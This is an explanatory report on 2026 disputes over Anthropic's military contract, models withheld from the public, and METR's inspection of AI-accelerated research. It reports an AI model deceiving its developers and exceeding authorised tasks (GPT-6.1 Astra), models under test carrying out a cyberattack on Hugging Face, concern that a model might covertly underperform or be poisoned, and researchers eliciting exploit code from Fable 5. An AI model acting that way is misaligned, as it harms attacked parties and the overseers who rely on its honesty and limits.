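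On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

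Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

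#### Two courts and two laws

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenges the designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The challenge to the other designation, made under an older law about national security systems, went to Lin in California.

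Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. As MeriTalk reported, she permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing.

Her order also covers what a developer can do to a model on a classified network. Michael first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. The model stays unchanged until someone installs a replacement, and the cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it. A week later Michael dropped the claim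 about interference during operations. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The appeals court took that fear more seriously. By April it had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026), but her two colleagues outvoted her on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority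 also found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the laws define the risk differently. The older law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin thought a supplier who argues about contract terms is plainly not an adversary. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so it could more easily apply to a supplier acting on principle.

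Both judges have a point on the technical question. A developer can give a model a restriction that users can't see, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Testing would catch a model that openly refused to pick targets, but it might miss one that picked them slightly less well. The same risk applies to every supplier's models, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk is a much stronger reason to test every version and buy from several companies than to exclude the one company that had stated its limits openly.

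#### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court agrees, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

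The exclusion is narrower than the one Hegseth originally announced. In the California case, the Justice Department accepted that military contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The courts' decisions may no longer make much practical difference inside the department. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the supplier.

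### The terms reported for OpenAI, Google and xAI

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised the concerns Anthropic did. The public details of those vendors' contracts are more complicated than he suggested.

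OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had accepted wording that allows "all lawful purposes", but listed its own limits against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own safety classifiers, keep staff with security clearances involved, and supply only models with safety training. After criticism, it added explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

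Amodei told his staff that this safety layer was "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the government's business, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat, but the criticism is fair for at least some uses. A classifier can detect that a request concerns people's movements, but it generally can't determine whether those people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

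Google reached a classified agreement in April 2026, according to the news site The Information. The terms reportedly allow use of its AI system for any lawful government purpose. They state that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. According to press reports in February, xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. xAI has not published limits comparable to OpenAI's.

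Anthropic lost its business with the department for insisting on limits, though it had almost no technical control over Claude Gov after delivery. OpenAI gave the department broader contractual rights but claims to have kept its classifiers running. If that is accurate, the contract allows a soldier more uses of OpenAI's model than were allowed with Claude Gov, but the soldier may be able to do less with it in practice. Google's reported terms would leave it with little contractual or technical control.

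None of these companies has published its full contract, and the arrangements may differ between systems. By September, troops were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, a military system for intelligence and targeting that the software company Palantir runs. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's classifiers work there as they do in its own cloud.

A government version can also be less useful than the public one. A US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home, where he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil doesn't let him build agents or connect a model to his email. His complaint was about lacking the tools that make a capable model productive, not about refusals. He was describing an unclassified platform, not the systems that intelligence analysts use, and his comparison was an impression rather than a measurement.

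### Mythos in US agencies

While the lawsuits continued, parts of the government were starting to use Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside the company access to the model in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access. The District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from that month that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to do the same.

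The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which was then excluding Anthropic as a security risk. Lin's March ruling had suspended the government-wide ban and one of the designations, but the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. It is not publicly known how the NSA reconciled its use of Mythos with that designation. Lin saw the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

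The evidence for Anthropic's briefings and for government access is good, because Anthropic described both under oath and the government did not dispute them. The evidence about the NSA is weaker, because it comes from press reports that don't establish which safeguards applied or whether the agency used the model for defence or attack. The reports do support the claim that some agencies had a Mythos-class model about two months before the public could use Fable 5.

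### Open-weight models in China and elsewhere

The American dispute arose because the military needed Anthropic's cooperation. A military that uses an open-weight model needs no such cooperation, because it can move the weights to an isolated network and train them on its own documents, and the developer may never know.

In a June 2024 paper, researchers from Chinese institutions including the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body, described ChatBIT, a military system built on an American model, Meta's Llama. They had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company replied that this use was unauthorised and the model outdated,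 but it could not take the weights back.

ChatBIT was a small model even then, with a modest training set. Its makers reported good results on their own tests, but that is not evidence that any military unit used it. The paper matters mainly because it shows that a licence restricts a foreign military about as little as Anthropic's usage policy restricted the Pentagon, and Meta had no contract it could cancel.

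Since 2025, the Chinese military has had strong domestic models to choose from. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and purchasing records in October 2025 and found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours, but this comparison does not measure the quality of the assessments.

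*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a broader study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most, but many universities and younger private firms also won contracts. The Chinese military appears to buy and adapt commercial technology, much as the American military does. Public tenders omit the most sensitive purchases, and they describe what the military wanted rather than what it received or how well it worked.

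A Chinese company would find it difficult to withhold consent in any case, because Chinese law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. The open weights matter more because the army can use them without asking, and so can everyone else. A smaller state that could never train a frontier model can adapt an open one for a tiny fraction of the cost. The adapted model has few restrictions but is usually not the strongest available.

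### Whether a state secretly holds stronger models

A more ambitious claim is that some state, rather than adapting a company's model, has secretly trained a general model of its own that is better than any company's. The argument for this usually begins with secrecy, which is weak evidence because intelligence agencies hide most things.

Cryptography provides better support, because intelligence agencies were ahead of the public there. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at Britain's GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Academics in the United States published essentially the same method, now called RSA, about four years later, in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

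The other precedent is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences affect the output, which gives clues about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir made the technique public around 1990. They noticed that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from the 1970s, was surprisingly resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had designed it to resist the attack, which both they and the NSA knew about by 1974. The NSA had asked IBM to keep quiet. IBM and the NSA were therefore about 16 years ahead of public research.

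These cases show that agencies can secretly be years ahead, but they are poor analogies for a frontier model. A handful of mathematicians made the discoveries with little equipment, in a field where academics had hardly begun to work. Most leading AI researchers work for companies or universities. The cases make it more plausible that an agency has a secret technique, such as a cheaper training method or a new way of attacking other people's models. The IBM case suggests another possibility, that a company makes the discovery and the government asks it not to publish.

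The usual reply is that nobody could hide the chips and the electricity. For a single training run, this is weaker than it sounds. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 from 2022 can do, that training keeps it busy 40% of the time, and that the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed is

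10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

The chips would draw 45 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The NSA built its data centre in Utah to draw 65 megawatts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion, while the United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence. An American agency could probably hide that power use and spending. China would find it harder, because export controls make the best chips scarce there and Chinese companies want them too.

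But one training run at that scale doesn't produce a lead. Developers get ahead by trying thousands of ideas, most of which fail. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A secret programme would need to match that effort against several companies at once and keep up as they improve. The chips and power this would require are a good reason to doubt that a secret programme could hold a lasting lead, though not to doubt that a secret model of some kind exists.

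People are probably harder to hide than chips. An agency would need hundreds of researchers and engineers whom companies pay extremely well, many of them foreign citizens who could not easily get a security clearance. If that many left their jobs and stopped publishing, colleagues would notice. During the Second World War, the United States hid the enormous Manhattan Project from the public, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

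What agencies buy is the best evidence of whether they have better models of their own, at least in the United States. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and considered compelling Anthropic to supply it. Michael voiced concern about the position troops would have been in if their only supplier had fallen behind. Officials with a better model of their own would have had little reason to act this way, unless it was so secret that Hegseth and Michael didn't know about it or ordinary troops couldn't use it.

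The reports that the NSA rushed to deploy Mythos are stronger evidence against a secret government model, because the NSA is the agency most likely to have one that is good at hacking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that the NSA already had a better model than Mythos. Suppose also that it had a 20% chance of rushing to deploy Mythos if it did, and a 90% chance if it did not. The reports, if true, would lower the 10% to about 2.4%. The 20% could be too low, since an agency might want Mythos just to see what its adversaries will soon have, but even at 50% the chance of a better model falls to about 6%.

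There is less evidence about China, where published tenders show the army adopting commercial models but reveal little about the intelligence services. A state could also get a strong model by stealing a company's weights, which would require no large research staff or training cluster and would leave far fewer public traces than developing one. The state would have the company's model without the classifiers, but it would be no further ahead than the company.

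Secret models for narrow purposes are much more likely, and at least one case is well reported. In March 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been building a language model from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations. Commercial models at the time were weak in spoken Arabic dialects, and no company had the intercepts. The unit relied on reservists who had worked at large technology companies. Such a model could understand a phone call between two people in the West Bank better than any public model and still be far worse at nearly everything else.

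## Strong models withheld from the public

There is little evidence that any state has secretly built a stronger model than the companies have. But we know that companies hold back strong models of their own, because they usually announce it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld a whole model from ordinary customers for a time, and the US government ordered or requested two other interruptions.

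| Model | Out of public reach | Who decided | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Anthropic | Never on general sale; the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, after 63 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | US Commerce Department | Returned, then succeeded by Fable 5.1 and 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) | OpenAI, at the government's request | Public since 9 July; newer models have followed |
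| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | OpenAI | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | From 30 September | Google | Restricted "for now" at launch, with no later change confirmed |

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to the about 50 partners in Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on 2 June, announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, including many in power, water and healthcare. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

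Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. In tests, it found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help. However, Anthropic rated the model's catastrophic risk as low, and according to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. Those rules are therefore a poor guide to which models Anthropic will withhold next.

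The partners' terms limited their use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so a bank could scan its code with the model but was not supposed to use it to write market research. Anthropic's staff had no such limit and had been using an early version since 24 February, 105 days before the public could use anything comparable.

In April, Anthropic did not plan to ever release Mythos Preview. According to a passage that Willison quotes, it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing other models as strong as Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later.

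The two conflict less than they appear to. The June post calls for safeguards "both strong and precise enough", and Anthropic launched Fable with strong but imprecise ones. It also doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

### The executive order and the June suspension

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. He had called off a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological advantage, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

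*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order, directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and the director of the NSA to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days. After that, the developer and officials together choose "trusted partners" to receive it next. Under the order's express terms, none of this authorizes compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

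In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports described them as a check before public release. The text doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, so a developer that followed every step could keep a model from the public for much longer than a month.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, but on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Fortune (2026) reported that it came from the Commerce Department and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)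 added that its other models were unaffected. These presumably included Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's foreign partners may have kept access to a model with very similar hacking skills.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the flaws and that every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

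The government's reasoning is harder to assess because the government gave Anthropic no details in the letter and had not published the directive when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

On 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a set of American organisations, while Fable 5, which had classifiers, stayed off for everyone. This order makes more sense if officials were worried about who the users were than if they were worried about what the model might do for a user. The controls on Fable ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers had it back the next day.

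Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy the method is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first. A scale like this would not have bound the Commerce Department, but it would have given both sides specific criteria to discuss.

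### Customers approved one at a time

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, attributes the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

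In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, posted on 26 June 2026, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, not that it had asked permission to serve them. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, none of whom OpenAI had named.

According to OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't dangerous enough to need a preview before wide release. It found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the parts needed for an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack on its own, so it fell below the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI said it agreed to the preview because this seemed the surest route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

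Quartz (2026) reported that the wider release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI's participation was officially voluntary, but its main competitor had just lost its newest product overnight, which probably made the request hard to refuse.

### Three models in September

In September, the companies themselves held models back. OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more safety testing after it saw that the model might reach the Critical level. On 1 September it still declined to name a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later, but only a handful of partners got the strongest hacking functions. Fortune (2026) linked this caution to a July incident in which OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

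OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

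This problem differs from the one with Mythos Preview, where Anthropic feared what some users would do with the model. Vetting users addresses that fear, but it does much less about a model that misleads the people it works for, however trustworthy they are. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also should not be counted as evidence that OpenAI has a much stronger model in reserve, because Astra may have been no more capable than the version OpenAI released in November.

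*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP story in Digital Journal, reports that Google followed on 30 September by withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being over safety concerns. In less than six months, all three companies with the strongest public models had withheld a model that was stronger, or at least newer, than those they had released.

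### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic tracks its models on a capability index that combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score. It adapted the method from Epoch AI, which uses item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, a model with capability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* should score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

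where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results at once, so two models can get comparable scores even if they took different tests.

Anthropic published the index as a graph. One outside analyst read it as giving about 153 points for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and about 161 for Mythos Preview. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models had gained 15.7 points a year, so the jump was worth

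(161 − 153) / 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years

or about six months of progress at the old pace. The public waited 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June, for a model of that class.

The six months measure how much better one model was than another, based on how long an improvement of that size would have taken at the past rate of progress. The 63 days measure how long people waited. These figures don't show that the public was six months behind, or that it caught up four months early. If a company made a model two years ahead of trend and released it the next day, the public would get a huge improvement after a one-day wait. The public would miss very little if the company withheld an ordinary model for a year.

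The estimate of six months is also rough. Misreading each score by one point would put the jump anywhere from 6 to 10 points, or from 4.6 to 7.6 months. Anthropic's own uncertainty is larger. Most of its benchmarks had become too easy for Mythos Preview, and near the top of a test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in estimated capability. The expected score is 95% when *a*(*C* − *D*) is 3 and 99% when it is 5. Anthropic also warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower the result. It found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. At the highest figure, the 61 days between the two models equal 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate.

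The graph reading can be partly checked against Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises by 13.6 points a year. The line would have risen by about 2.3 points in 61 days, so if Opus 4.6 was on the line, the jump was about 8.1 points, which agrees well with the graph. The line takes 0.43 years to rise 5.8 points, so Mythos Preview arrived about five months earlier than Anthropic's past progress would have predicted.

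Customers did get models newer than Opus 4.6 during the 63 days. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it about one point above the same trend line. That cut Mythos Preview's lead over the company's best public model from about eight points to about four and a half. Opus 4.8 was also on sale by early June. Rival companies' models may have narrowed the gap further, but this is hard to measure with Anthropic's index because it has few tests in common with outside results.

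A single score also hides the gap in exploit writing, the skill Anthropic was worried about. Opus 4.8 turned Firefox crashes into working attacks only about a tenth as often as Mythos 5 did. The intermediate releases did little to close that gap, as did Fable 5, which routes such requests to Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers waited at most 63 days for most work, but after that they were still waiting for comparable skill at writing exploits.

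### When cost keeps a version back

Companies sometimes keep their best version from customers even when nobody thinks it dangerous. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A few weeks later, Google released its system, Gemini Deep Think, to subscribers of its most expensive plan. The blog post *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* points out that these subscribers received a version that reached only bronze level, while selected mathematicians got the one that had won gold. Google explained that the gold-medal version took hours to work on a hard problem, while the subscribers' version was faster and better suited to everyday use.

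Hours of reasoning on each question use a great deal of computing, and few subscribers would want to pay for that or wait for it. Google described the released version as a variation of the competition model, which does not make clear how much the two differed in their weights and how much only in thinking time. OpenAI did not expect to release a model with that level of mathematical skill for several months. It also built an experimental model for protein engineering from a smaller version of GPT-4o. The same post lists this specialised system as unavailable to the public, though very few people would have had a use for it.

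Shortages can also limit access to a model that is already public. In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol much faster on Cerebras chips, but offered this only to selected customers until it had more capacity. When Fable 5 returned that month, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and charged extra after that. Public models are also usually available only to people who pay. Anthropic now charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for version 5.1.

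Limits based on cost tend to fade as computing gets cheaper, whereas a limit based on safety stays until somebody decides to lift it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, because a company without enough chips to serve everyone has an incentive to say it is limiting access for safety. Nothing Anthropic published about Mythos Preview suggests it did this, though a company that did would be unlikely to disclose it.

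### Who should get a strong model first?

Anthropic's argument for giving defenders a head start is strongest for software flaws, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, including people who never had access to the model. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined that month, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. Willison, who was not a trusted partner, thought that giving trusted partners extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

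But a head start helps only to the extent that people use it to repair flaws. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them, and a long list of known but unrepaired flaws is itself a danger if it leaks. The head start may also be short. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome flaws, while writing about a third as much text. That is only one benchmark and one company. Anthropic also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need tools like this, but only about 200 had been offered them.

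The main objection is that somebody has to choose those 200. The post on Deep Think objected to relying on "deliberately dumber models when specialists have access to smarter ones", even though Deep Think was a mathematics system that posed no threat. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest companies, several of which sell AI themselves. The restriction to cybersecurity limits how much these partners could gain from early access. It does not apply to Anthropic, which could use the model for any work, including building the next one.

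Government involvement moves some of this power to officials without making it easier to check. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could have the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, according to AsiaOne. The executive order provides some process, but much of it is secret. The NSA's director sets the threshold using classified tests. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it can gain from seeing a model early. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but it leaves the agencies to write them.

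David Sacks, a co-leader of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny, saying that its chief executive had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried". This is partly fair, because a company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell can expect officials to want a say in who buys it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected in June that this should happen under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

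Trahan, who distrusts the officials, and Anthropic, which had to obey them, were therefore asking for much the same thing. A delay can be worthwhile if people use it to fix flaws, but choosing the customers in private, without saying who was refused or why, doesn't get flaws fixed any sooner.

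## What outside inspectors found about models used inside the companies

Staff at an AI company have often been using a new model for weeks while the company is still deciding which customers may have it. Before a public launch, the company needs time to run safety tests, build classifiers and get enough chips to serve millions of people, but its engineers can start using the model as soon as it runs reliably. Their use helps the company find the model's faults and build the next model, so waiting for the public launch would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Some models are only ever used internally.

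According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post of 9 November, the models had already helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" during prerelease testing. A launch date therefore tells outsiders when the public got a model, and very little about when the company did. Employees can also spend far more computing on a hard problem than a subscriber can. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, as putting the difference at "like 10,000x more compute". That is a figure of speech more than a measurement. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

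Apart from the companies' own statements, most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI agents.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest inspection so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research.

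According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the project between 12 August and 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from the main stages of training, the computing each stage used, staffing figures, employee surveys and its own forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR try the unreleased models, and that METR did not ask to. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected.

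This inspection is easy to confuse with a second arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. When Anthropic made the announcement, the assessment had two weeks left to run. Some of the six may have worked on it part-time throughout, which would fit the figure of two and a half. But the November findings rest mainly on records and interviews, and they do not show what six people with an employee's access could learn in a year.

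#### How fast the scores were rising

Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, Anthropic's capability index, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

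The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate, because it covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The choice of tasks also limits the result, since a model can get much better at problems with a checkable answer without improving as much at messy work.

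METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

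Including internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The change is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove much about the speed, but it does mean that people outside the company were working from incomplete data. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public releases can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are on the graph.

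#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

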